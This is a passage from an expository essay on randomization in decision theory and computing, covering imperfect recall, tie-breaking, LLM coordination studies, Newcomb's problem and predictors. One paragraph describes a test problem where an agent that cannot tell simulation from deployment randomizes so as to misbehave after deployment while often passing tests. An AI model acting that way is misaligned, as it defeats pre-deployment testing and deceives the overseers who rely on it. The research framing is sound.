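The last plan is the best, but the driver has to keep track of the signs already skipped. A driver without that record has to treat every sign the same way, but skipping signs at random still recovers about 70% of what memory would save. Here that is less than one unit of cost. If the total cost were just the sum of the costs of each stop, neither memory nor randomizing would help, because the best choice at one sign would not depend on the choices at the others.

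Randomizing can also make a much larger difference. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies agents that react only to what they currently observe. We can picture its example as a robot moving between two rooms that look identical. In the first room, pressing button A earns 1 point and moves the robot to the second, where pressing button B earns 1 point and moves it back. Pressing the wrong button loses 1 point and leaves the robot where it is. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A robot that always presses the same button totals −8 at best, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 0. A robot that can tell which room it is in totals 10. One that remembers only its last press, and alternates, totals at least 8, so a single bit of memory helps far more here than randomizing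 does.

Both the robot and the drivers affect what happens to them next. Kalai and Solan (2003), in *Randomization and simplification in dynamic decision-making*, show that chance can help a simple plan even when the agent has no influence on its surroundings. An earlier version, *Randomization and Simplification*, gives the example of a mayor in a town where two rainy days always precede one sunny day. The mayor's plan can have only two states, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and changes state according to the day's weather. The best deterministic plan is to carry an umbrella every day, which is right two thirds of the time. The best random plan is:

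1. After a sunny day, take the umbrella.
2. After a rainy day with the umbrella, toss a fair coin to decide whether to leave it at home the next day.
3. After a rainy day without it, leave it at home again.

This is right three quarters of the time. In one cycle out of four, the coin gives the perfect sequence, which a deterministic plan could produce only with a third state to count the rainy days. The mayor only ever needs to randomize the change of state, not the action. Randomizing does not always help. If three rainy days precede each sunny one, no random two-state plan beats carrying the umbrella every day. Kalai and Solan leave open whether randomizing would still help if tossing the coin took effort.

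Animals also seem to use randomness in place of memory. Icard describes experiments by Armando Machado (1993), who rewarded pigeons for pecking two keys so that all sequences of a given length came up equally often. The birds learned to alternate when they had to balance single pecks, and to repeat left, left, right, right when they had to balance pairs. No bird learned the eight-peck cycle needed to balance triples, but almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

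Random behaviour can also be a by-product of forgetting. In Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, an agent recalls a few of its past experiences at random, treats them as its whole history, and picks the action that looks best. Its choices vary even after a very long time, although it never decides to randomize. If it recalls three experiences on average, it recalls none 5% of the time and falls back on its initial beliefs. The agent may also return to a risky option after bad results because it does not recall them. As the number of recalled experiences grows, its behaviour approaches that of an agent with full memory. Variable choices are therefore poor evidence that an agent is following a mixed strategy.

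### Counting without a list

Icard's last example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people came in over a year but has no room for a list of names. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy (1999) studied problems of this kind. One good method is to randomly pick a *hash function*, a fixed formula that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random. The owner keeps only the smallest number so far, Z, and estimates the count as 1/Z. Returning customers get the same number as before, so they don't change Z. With 999 different customers, Z averages 0.001. An estimate from a single minimum is within a factor of two of the true count less than half the time, but averaging the minima from 100 hash functions reduces the typical error to about 10%. No deterministic method with so little memory gives a close estimate for every possible sequence of customers.

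The owner randomizes only once, at the start, so this method is a mixture of small deterministic plans, one for each hash function. Icard, however, treats it as one more behaviour that no such mixture can match. An owner with a prior over the possible sequences could find a single hash function that does at least as well on average. Randomizing is useful here because it gives a guarantee for every sequence, as it did for Aaronson's string of bits. The absent-minded driver, by contrast, gains from flipping a coin even though nothing about the highway is uncertain.

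### Whether the random source is itself a memory

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which has to store a number that changes with every call, or it would return the same value each time. An agent with such a generator therefore has some memory, and one can object that the benefits attributed to randomness in the comparisons above come from this hidden memory.

The objection is correct for some generators. If the generator keeps its state between exits and the driver knows the starting seed, the driver can tell from the output which exit this is. The driver can then get home every time and earn 4, three times as much as with the coin. If forgetting also resets the generator, it produces the same number at both exits, and the driver again earns only 0 or 1. The 4/3 payoff applies to a source whose output is independent at each exit and doesn't help the driver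 identify the exit, such as thermal noise or a generator on another machine.

A 32-bit seed would make little sense for the one-bit learner, because three more bits of ordinary memory do better than perfect coin tosses. A generator makes sense when the agent cannot use the generator's storage for anything else, for instance because the operating system maintains it for many programs. An engineer who restores an agent from a saved copy should check whether the copy includes the seed, because if it does, the agent will repeat its earlier draws.

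### Agents that are copied, tested or made to forget

Forgetful AI agents are common even though computer memory is cheap. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give several reasons for this in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Designers may make an agent delete private data. Users may run many copies of a program, none of which can see what the others know. A tester may run an agent in a simulation and then deploy it with no memory of the test. In one example, a company puts a recommendation program on many phones that will be out of contact for a day. If the program is deterministic, every user sees the same content and the company learns very little.

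*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns such cases into test problems. In one, an agent gains 10 from misbehaving after deployment and 1 from behaving well. The tester may first run it in simulation up to twice, with a probability of 4/5 each time, and discards it (payoff 0) if it misbehaves there. The agent can't tell simulation from deployment. Always behaving well earns it 1 and always misbehaving earns 2 on average, but behaving well at random about 55% of the time earns about 2.4. The calculation is much like the driver's, but here the agent's randomizing works against the tester.

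In another set of problems, privacy requires an agent searching for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, to forget everyone it finds unsuitable. After it rejects someone, the agent has the same information as before, so a deterministic rule would pick that person again.

The best probabilities can be hard to compute. With full memory, a lone agent can compute its best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. For a forgetful agent, the 2023 paper shows that even deciding whether some plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. This includes problems where every decision looks the same to the agent and no run has more than three decisions. The hardness arises because the payoff can be any polynomial in the agent's probabilities, and polynomials are hard to maximize.

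An easier goal is a plan that the agent cannot improve by changing its action on one occasion while otherwise keeping to the plan, which is the standard Aumann and colleagues applied to the driver. Hill-climbing methods find approximate solutions of this kind in polynomial time, but they can stop at a poor one. Suppose an agent chooses twice, and the payoff is 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for a mismatch. An agent that always goes left cannot gain by changing either choice alone, although always going right would give a higher payoff. On the 61 test problems of the 2026 paper, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on only 28%. The best of the *regret matching* methods, which shift probability towards actions that would have done better so far, settled on a solution in 90%. On the problems the paper reports in detail, the hill-climbing methods reached the best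 possible payoff wherever the solver had established it, but the solver had done so only for fairly small problems.

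## Breaking ties between options and between identical agents

An agent with a perfect memory can still have no reason to prefer one option to another. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey that starves halfway between two equal bales of hay because nothing favours either. Leibniz held that "there can be no choice" between absolutely indifferent things, since a choice needs a reason. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit answers with the example of a guest offered a bowl of sweets that all look the same. The guest may take only one, would rather have one than none, and simply takes one. She calls this *picking* as opposed to choosing, a distinction that she and Sidney Morgenbesser set out in 1977.

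The guest has a good reason to take some sweet, and doesn't need a further reason to take a particular one. The guest could toss a coin or take the nearest sweet. As Icard notes, decision theory accepts any way of breaking such a tie, random or not. A program can take the first option on its list.

Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can always make a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity within a fixed time, so an agent facing a near-tie may fail to decide by its deadline. Suppose a donkey must choose between two bales of hay, at positions 0 and 1, and let A(x) be its position after t hours if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If a small change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position, A must take every value between 0 and 1. Some starting points therefore leave the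 donkey between the bales after t hours, however large t is.

A rule such as "if in doubt, go left" doesn't help, because the donkey must then decide whether it is in doubt. Random jolts don't help either. They prevent anyone from balancing the donkey on purpose, but they can push it towards the balance point as easily as away from it.

Computer engineers met this problem in circuits that check for a signal from an outside device, where 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes. A circuit that samples the signal while the voltage is rising may read 2.5 volts, which some components treat as a no and others as a yes. The chance that the circuit still has not settled falls exponentially with time, so engineers make failures negligible by having it wait slightly longer. A program that compares two stored numbers avoids the problem because the numbers are already discrete, and it can apply any tie-breaking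 rule immediately.

### Copies that cannot diverge

The choice of tie-breaking rule starts to matter when another agent uses the same rule. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo driverless cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who go ahead, but two cars that both give way block each other.

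*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) recounts Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical deterministic computers without names cannot break this kind of symmetry. For example, suppose a ring of these computers must elect a leader, and they all run the same program, start in the same state and act in step. In the first round they all send the same messages to their neighbours, so they all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. The same happens in every later round. If one computer ever declares itself leader, they all do, regardless of how much memory or computing time they have.

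Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh solved the problem with random numbers for a ring of known size n:

1. Each computer draws a number from 1 to n and sends it round the ring.
2. Any computer that sees a higher number than its own drops out.
3. If one computer alone has the highest number, it becomes leader. Otherwise, those that tied draw again.

The computers have no names, so each can recognise its own message only by counting n steps, where n is the number of computers in the ring. Each computer must therefore be given n. In a ring of three, the first draw produces a leader with probability 5/9. No fixed number of rounds guarantees a leader, but the probability that the tie lasts forever is zero.

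Suppose two copies of a program need to use the same printer, which jams if both send a job at once. In each round, each copy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send. The probability that exactly one sends is 1/2. If E is the expected number of rounds until that happens, then E = 1 + E/2, so E = 2. The chance that this still hasn't happened after ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

Fair coins work badly for larger groups. If ten copies each send with probability 1/2, exactly one sends in only about 1% of rounds. Sending with probability 1/10 raises this to 39%, but the copies must know how many of them there are. The *randomized backoff* used in early Ethernet networks works without this information. After a collision, each device waits a random number of time slots, and it doubles the range of possible waits after each further collision, up to a limit. The devices therefore spread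 out more when there are more of them.

All this works only if the copies draw independently. Two copies that start the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed collide every time. If the copies have different serial numbers, they don't need randomness, because the one with the lower number can go first.

When agents can see each other's random draws, they can avoid even the first collision. Patil and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game that rewards them only if they choose different actions. Methods that gave both agents the same deterministic network succeeded about half the time. Pairs always succeeded with the method they propose, in which each agent draws a random number that the other can see, and the network uses the ranking of the two numbers to give the agents different roles.

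### When agents need to match

Independent coin tosses are harmful when agents want to make the same choice, like the two friends trying to meet at one of two cafés. Ten friends tossing separate coins would all pick the same café once in 512 attempts, on average. According to *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026), if the players cannot communicate, the only equilibrium that treats both options alike is for each player to toss a fair coin. If they can communicate, they can name a leader and copy the leader's choice, so that they always match.

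Distributed computing has the same difficulty. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will agree on a yes or a no if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. Michael Ben-Or had already published a randomized solution in 1983. The computers vote in rounds. A computer that sees a clear enough majority adopts it; otherwise it tosses a coin for its next vote. Eventually enough coins land the same way for the computers to agree, but the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of computers. Michael Rabin showed, also in 1983, that if all the computers can see the same coin toss, they agree within a few rounds on average.

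A fixed convention, such as always going to the nearer café, is simpler than a shared coin toss and works as well unless somebody is trying to predict the result. Two guards who must act together to stop an intruder need to be at the same gate. If they always meet at the main gate, the intruder uses the other one, and if they toss separate coins, they end up at different gates half the time. If they both follow a single coin toss that the intruder can't see, they go to the same gate and the intruder can't predict which one.

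A convention also has to be shared by everyone who relies on it. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which it is. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 to remove the wall. If they have never agreed what the light means, using it is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". In its reasoning, each model described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one. Alphabetical order is no safer as a rule, because the order can change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). When the researchers added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall.

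### Copies of one language model

One might expect copies of one model to share conventions and to have trouble giving different answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested both expectations by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name a city, a colour and ten similar things. Some had only to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. Each model's partner was a copy of itself. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

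| Task | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models understood the task, since their reasoning in the third condition was mostly about finding obscure answers. But copies tend to find the same obscure answer, whereas pairs of different models agreed only 9% of the time when they were supposed to differ. Lowering the temperature made copies agree more in all three conditions, which helped when they had to match and hurt when they had to differ. Raising it had the opposite effect, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. Having the models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random reduced agreement between copies to 12%.

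Telling a model that its partner is a copy does not reliably help. Ballestero and colleagues found little effect on average. In the cat-and-dog game, it made things worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases when it wasn't told, but in only 5% when it was. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information.

Many tasks require agents to separate at one moment and come together at the next. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a Qwen model eight targets to clear in ten steps without communicating. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it, and in another only if both did. Copies that only reasoned about the scene succeeded in 41% of the first kind of task and 97% of the second. Asking each copy to predict the other's move changed these rates to 73% and 87%. Predicting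 helped the copies separate, but it could also lead them to different targets when they needed to meet and several targets looked equally good.

Raising the temperature cannot solve both problems. If two agents choose independently among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick different targets at most 7/8 of the time and clear all eight in four steps at most 27% of the time. These limits hold for any model at any temperature. Evenly spread probabilities come closest to the limits, but they are the worst for matching. Yuan and colleagues instead told each copy to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that fitted its label, "Leader" or "Follower". Success rose to at least 99% on both tasks. Labels alone had not been enough, because neither label was tied to particular targets.

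Some newer models use randomness to break ties without being told to. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, placed 81 copies of a model on a grid, where each had to pick one of three roles so that it matched none of its six neighbours. The agents had no memory and saw only their neighbours. Wang also gave them a die whose weights they could set, with no advice on using it. GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B always or nearly always took the move that looked best, and still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes rolled the die and temporarily accepted an extra conflict. It eliminated all conflicts in both of its runs, after 22 and 34 rounds, and then stopped rolling.

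Claude argued that a neighbour with the same role sees the same situation, so identical choices would preserve the conflict. This is Angluin's argument, but it didn't quite apply because neighbours on this grid never moved at the same time. The die helped by moving agents out of positions where any one change would make things worse. In a second task, where twelve agents moved in opposite directions along three lanes, the die roughly halved the number of blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agents. Claude's answers already varied without the die, and Claude agents settled into one-way lanes sooner when they didn't have one.

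The evidence on shared resources is less clear. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had used the resource at random, with probability equal to its capacity divided by the group size, they would have overloaded it in about 26 to 31% of rounds in typical set-ups. But the models' payoff also rewarded staying away from an overloaded resource. With three agents and room for one, the random equilibrium under that payoff is for each agent to use the resource half the time, which overloads it in half the rounds. The incentives may therefore explain much of the gap between the models and random choice. The groups also mixed different models and personalities, so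 the results are weak evidence about identical agents.

### When one model rejects the same person everywhere

Tie-breaking rules also affect the people a model ranks. Suppose 100 equally good applicants apply to five firms that each interview 25 people. If all five firms use the same model with the same deterministic tie-break, 25 people get five interviews each and 75 get none. If each firm holds its own lottery, only about 24 people get none. Every firm interviews equally good candidates either way, so no firm has a reason of its own to switch to a lottery.

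Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that firms should switch to randomized selection. They build on work by Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) about algorithms that shut the same people out of many opportunities at once, and cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring tools. They extend the argument to people who are not exactly tied. If two patients need one kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, even though the difference between them may be smaller than the error in the estimate. Following the philosopher John Broome, they propose a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

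The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, and the lottery were weighted accordingly, the second would still get the kidney one time in a hundred. Jain and colleagues accept the point and suggest giving some places to the strongest candidates outright and holding a lottery only among those near the cut-off. In one set of simulations, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20%, while expected benefit fell by 2%. On Swiss unemployment records, a lottery of this kind reduced the selection's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

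Someone who cares only about total benefit may still object to even that loss. Jain and colleagues reply that the loss can be illusory when predictions are so uncertain, but in their own data it was usually small but not zero. A weighted lottery also doesn't correct a biased score, because someone the model consistently underrates will have poor odds everywhere. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal trials, where a verdict should depend on what the defendant did and not on a comparison with others.

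The firms' lotteries must also be independent. If the supplier runs them all from the same seed and the same list of applicants, the same 75 people will get no interview at any firm.

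## Choosing in front of a predictor

Two copies of a program tend to make the same choice, so anyone who has one copy can run it to forecast the other. People who know an agent well can also forecast its choices, though less reliably. Suppose a forecaster acts before the agent does, for instance by putting money in a box or leaving it empty. The agent's choice can't cause what has already happened, so Icard's condition holds and the proof against randomizing seems to apply. But the choice is evidence of what the forecaster did, and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take that evidence into account.

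### Newcomb's problem with a coin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

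Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it can cause. The million is already there or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent should take both. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what to expect on learning that it has been performed. The expected utility formula therefore uses p(s | a), the probability of state s given act a, instead of p(s). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Nozick reported in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) that, of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

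Suppose the agent can decide by tossing coins, and the predictor can foresee the odds but not the outcome. The predictor fills the opaque box if the agent is more likely to take one box than two. *Cheating Omega*, a forum post, proposes tossing two coins and taking both boxes only if both land tails. The predictor then puts in the million, and the agent averages $1,000,250. By raising the chance of taking both boxes towards one half, the agent can average almost $500 more than the million.

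Nozick had ruled this out in a footnote. If the predictor foresees that the agent will consciously randomize, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the plan with two coins earns only $250 on average. If the predictor detects the plan with probability d, the agent gains $250 on average but loses an average of d × $1 million, so the plan is worthwhile only if d is below 1 in 4,000. A commenter on the post suggested a graded penalty, in which the predictor removes a share of the million equal to the agent's probability of taking both boxes. Each percentage point of that probability then costs the agent $10,000 and earns it an average of $10.

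A causal reasoner would not toss the coins, with or without the penalty, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque one. An agent who tosses coins will sometimes leave that $1,000 behind.

### Death in Damascus

Causal reasoners can settle on a choice in Newcomb's problem, but not in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier using reliable predictions, and the man survives only if he is not in the city it names.

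Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let x be the man's probability that the book lists Damascus. Staying is worth 10(1 − x) by the causal calculation, and leaving is worth 10x. If he expects to stay, he should think the book probably lists Damascus, so leaving looks better. Once he decides to leave, he should think it probably lists Aleppo, so staying looks better. Both cities are worth 0 by the evidential calculation if the predictor is perfect.

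Philosophers call a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who is sure of making it. Neither city is ratifiable for a causal reasoner, but *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) credits Harper with observing that a 50-50 mixture is ratifiable. A man who is sure he will toss a fair coin has no more reason to expect Death in one city than in the other, so neither looks better to him than the toss. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, the man survives half the time. If Death's predictions are right with probability r, going to either city without a coin is worth 10(1 − r) on average, so the coin adds 10(r − ½). That is 4 when r is 0.9 and 0 when Death is only guessing. Armendt also mentions a version by Paul Weirich in which the coin doesn't help, because Death knows when the man has randomized and hunts him down wherever he is.

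One answer for a causal reasoner without a coin is to keep deliberating. In the example in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the man's life is worth $1,000 to him and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. If he starts out 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 to him and leaving is worth $899. He therefore becomes more inclined to leave, which makes him think Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and he calculates again. If he adjusts his beliefs gradually, he ends up giving himself a 50.05% chance of staying. Both options are then worth $499.50, so he has no reason to change his beliefs further.

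Causal theorists disagree about how this resting point bears on the man's choice. James Joyce holds that the man should not act until he has used all the free information available, including what he learns from his own inclinations, and that he may then go to either city. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person would have the balanced beliefs from the start, and treats acting on them as a kind of mixed choice. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal miscalculates expected utility in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's. Armendt says that the man may stop deliberating at any time and do what looks best then, and advises anyone who can see where the deliberation is heading to "just pick".

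None of this saves the man if Death has foreseen which city he will pick. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) objects that a causal reasoner knows he is doomed, yet calculates as though each city gave him an even chance of survival.

### Paying for the coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed uses this point to argue against causal decision theory. In his example, a merchant offers to let a fair coin decide where the man goes, for a small fee. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the toss, and where he will go if he doesn't, but not how the coin will land. Buying raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Ahmed compares the choice to hide-and-seek, which is better played against someone who can't predict where you will hide.

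A causal reasoner never buys the toss. Staying is worth 10(1 − x) and leaving is worth 10x. These average 5, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth 5 − f. This is the proof against randomizing, with a fee added. It works because the causal calculation uses the same x for all three options. Even a free toss would only tie with staying and leaving, and only when x is one half.

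The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in a blog post also called *Dicing with death* that this leaves out deliberation. A causal reasoner ends up undecided between the cities, so something other than reasoning has to break the tie. The result depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie is broken. Schwarz gives the following average scores.

| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
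|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal reasoner does better in the first two cases. Ahmed's argument needs the third, and Schwarz argues that causal decision theory doesn't clearly recommend indecision there. An undecided man who knows that Death has foreseen the tie-break expects to die, so buying the toss or going to either city looks better than staying undecided. But once he is sure he will buy, going straight to Aleppo looks better still, because it gives him the same even chance without the fee. No state of mind is stable, and the theory gives no recommendation unless someone adds a rule for such cases. Schwarz allows that deciding to buy may be the best of the unstable states. He adds that the evidential verdict is less obvious when the fee is high. If the man must give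 up his arms for the toss, he may well think that he could keep them and have the same chance by walking to Aleppo.

The third case is realistic for software. If a program breaks ties by taking the first option on a list, or by using a random seed stored in its saved copy, anyone with that copy can predict how it will break them.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, doubts that the story makes sense without an explanation of how Death can predict the man so well but not the coin. Lu argues that with such an explanation it is less clear that the man should buy the coin, and argues that causal theorists can simply accept their theory's verdict. But a forecaster with a copy of the agent's program and no access to its source of thermal noise could predict the agent well and not its coin tosses, and agents who toss will do better against that forecaster than agents who don't.

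Causal theorists have a good answer to a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. As Lu explains, Joyce says that people who take both boxes end up poorer because the predictor gave them worse options, and that they made the best of what they had. That answer is harder to give here, because those who buy the toss and those who refuse it both face one safe city and one deadly one.

Soares and Levinstein use the case to support a third theory, *functional decision theory*. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a predictor's mind. If the man's procedure outputs "Aleppo", Death's copy does too, so he should buy the toss. By the same reasoning, he should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein admit that the theory is incomplete. It still lacks an account of what would follow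 if a mathematical function had a different output, and of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same.

### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer that a causal reasoner accepts even though accepting loses money on average and refusing costs nothing. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way to randomize.

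At least one box contains $3 whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer's probabilities that the first and second boxes are full must add up to at least 1. One of them is therefore at least one half. By the causal calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it and expects to gain at least 50 cents. But whichever box the buyer takes is full only 25% of the time, which makes it worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. After paying, the buyer agrees with this estimate and regrets the purchase. An evidential reasoner values either box at 75 cents from the start and buys neither.

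The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal reasoner expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing, but on Monday the buyer has no way to commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

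Suppose the buyer can toss a coin whose result the seller can't predict. If the seller has filled one box, the buyer picks it half the time and makes an average profit of 50 cents. If she has filled both, the profit is $2. An evidential reasoner with such a coin should accept an offer that it would otherwise refuse. The coin doesn't reliably help a causal reasoner, who considers tossing it only when the two boxes look equally good and even then may break the tie another way, such as alphabetically. A theory that requires ratifiable choices does better, since choosing a box by a fair toss is the only ratifiable option.

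The seller can respond with a penalty like Nozick's and leave both boxes empty if she predicts a coin toss. A buyer who tosses then loses the whole dollar, and no option is ratifiable. But this penalty can also keep the seller from making money, because a causal reasoner who suspects that both boxes are empty won't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have the seller watch for the toss itself and empty the boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so the causal reasoner picks a box without tossing and loses 25 cents on average, as before.

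The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a causal reasoner well enough. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one box at $1.20 or more, but the box the buyer takes is worth only 96 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

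Another objection is that losing money over two days doesn't show that a theory is wrong. Evidential reasoners also change their minds over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, they would pay beforehand to commit to taking one, but would take both once they saw the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent in that case learns something between the two decisions, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. A causal theorist could avoid paying the 20 cents by following on Tuesday whatever plan looked best on Monday, but doing so doesn't help if the boxes are the only offer.

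The most promising repair is to replace the buyer's single prior with several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. The buyer then judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Such a buyer declines to buy either box, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is better on every distribution. This way of valuing choices is not convex, so the proof against randomizing doesn't apply. By tossing a hidden coin, the buyer can expect at least 50 cents whichever box is full, and so has a positive reason to toss it. Under the same rule, the man in Damascus would pay a small fee for the merchant's coin. However, the rule can lead an agent to refuse both of two opposite bets when one of them must be favourable, which some philosophers consider irrational.

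### When a coin helps

Evidential reasoners can lose money to a predictor too. In a case from Soares and Levinstein, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cause $1 million of damage. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to demand $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner won't. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying is a sign that the house has no termites. If one house in a hundred has termites, such homeowners get the letter in the 99 cases without termites and pay $1,000 each time for nothing. Causal and functional reasoners refuse to pay. The philosopher Brian Weatherson describes another game with a predictor in which evidential reasoners foreseeably do worse than some causal ones.

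We can work out the value of a coin without settling which theory is right if we compare the average results of agents who use one with those of agents who don't. The table makes this comparison for the three main cases, with perfect predictors in the first and last. The final column gives the chance of detection above which the coin is no longer worth using.

| Case | Best result without a coin | Hidden coin | Punished coin | Detection limit |
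|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, two coins | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $250 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Two boxes for sale | $0 | at least $0.50 | −$1 | at least 1 in 3 |
| Death in Damascus, free coin | 0 | 5 | 0 | none |

Randomizing protects an agent when the danger comes from being predicted accurately and the predictor can't foresee the random outcome. Knowing that the man will toss a coin doesn't help Death, unless Death can also punish him for tossing it. Randomizing is harmful when the predictor rewards predictability. Newcomb's predictor does this under Nozick's rule, and so may a player who gives up some payoff to simulate a partner before cooperating. An agent that wants the million can safely have a coin, as long as the predictor foresees that the agent won't use it.

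## Agents that simulate one another

Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but anyone with a copy of an AI agent can run it and see what it does. What they learn depends on whether their copy produces the same random numbers as the original. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice may test it first. The robot picks each move with probability one third, using its own random number generator. If Alice's test reproduces the generator's output, she learns which move the robot will play and wins every time. Otherwise, she learns only that each move is equally likely, which gives her no advantage.

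Bob could also keep three robots, each with its own fixed move, and roll a die to decide which to send. Any test of that robot reveals its move, because Bob rolls the die before Alice looks.

In rock-paper-scissors, Alice's gain is Bob's loss, so Bob wants to stop her from simulating him. He may want her to simulate him when both could gain by cooperating.

### Trust when Alice sees the draw

In another game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which his robot would invest at a profit of $40,000. If the robot cooperates, they split the profit. If it defects, it keeps Alice's money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

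| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without an inspection, Bob does best to send a robot that defects whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing.

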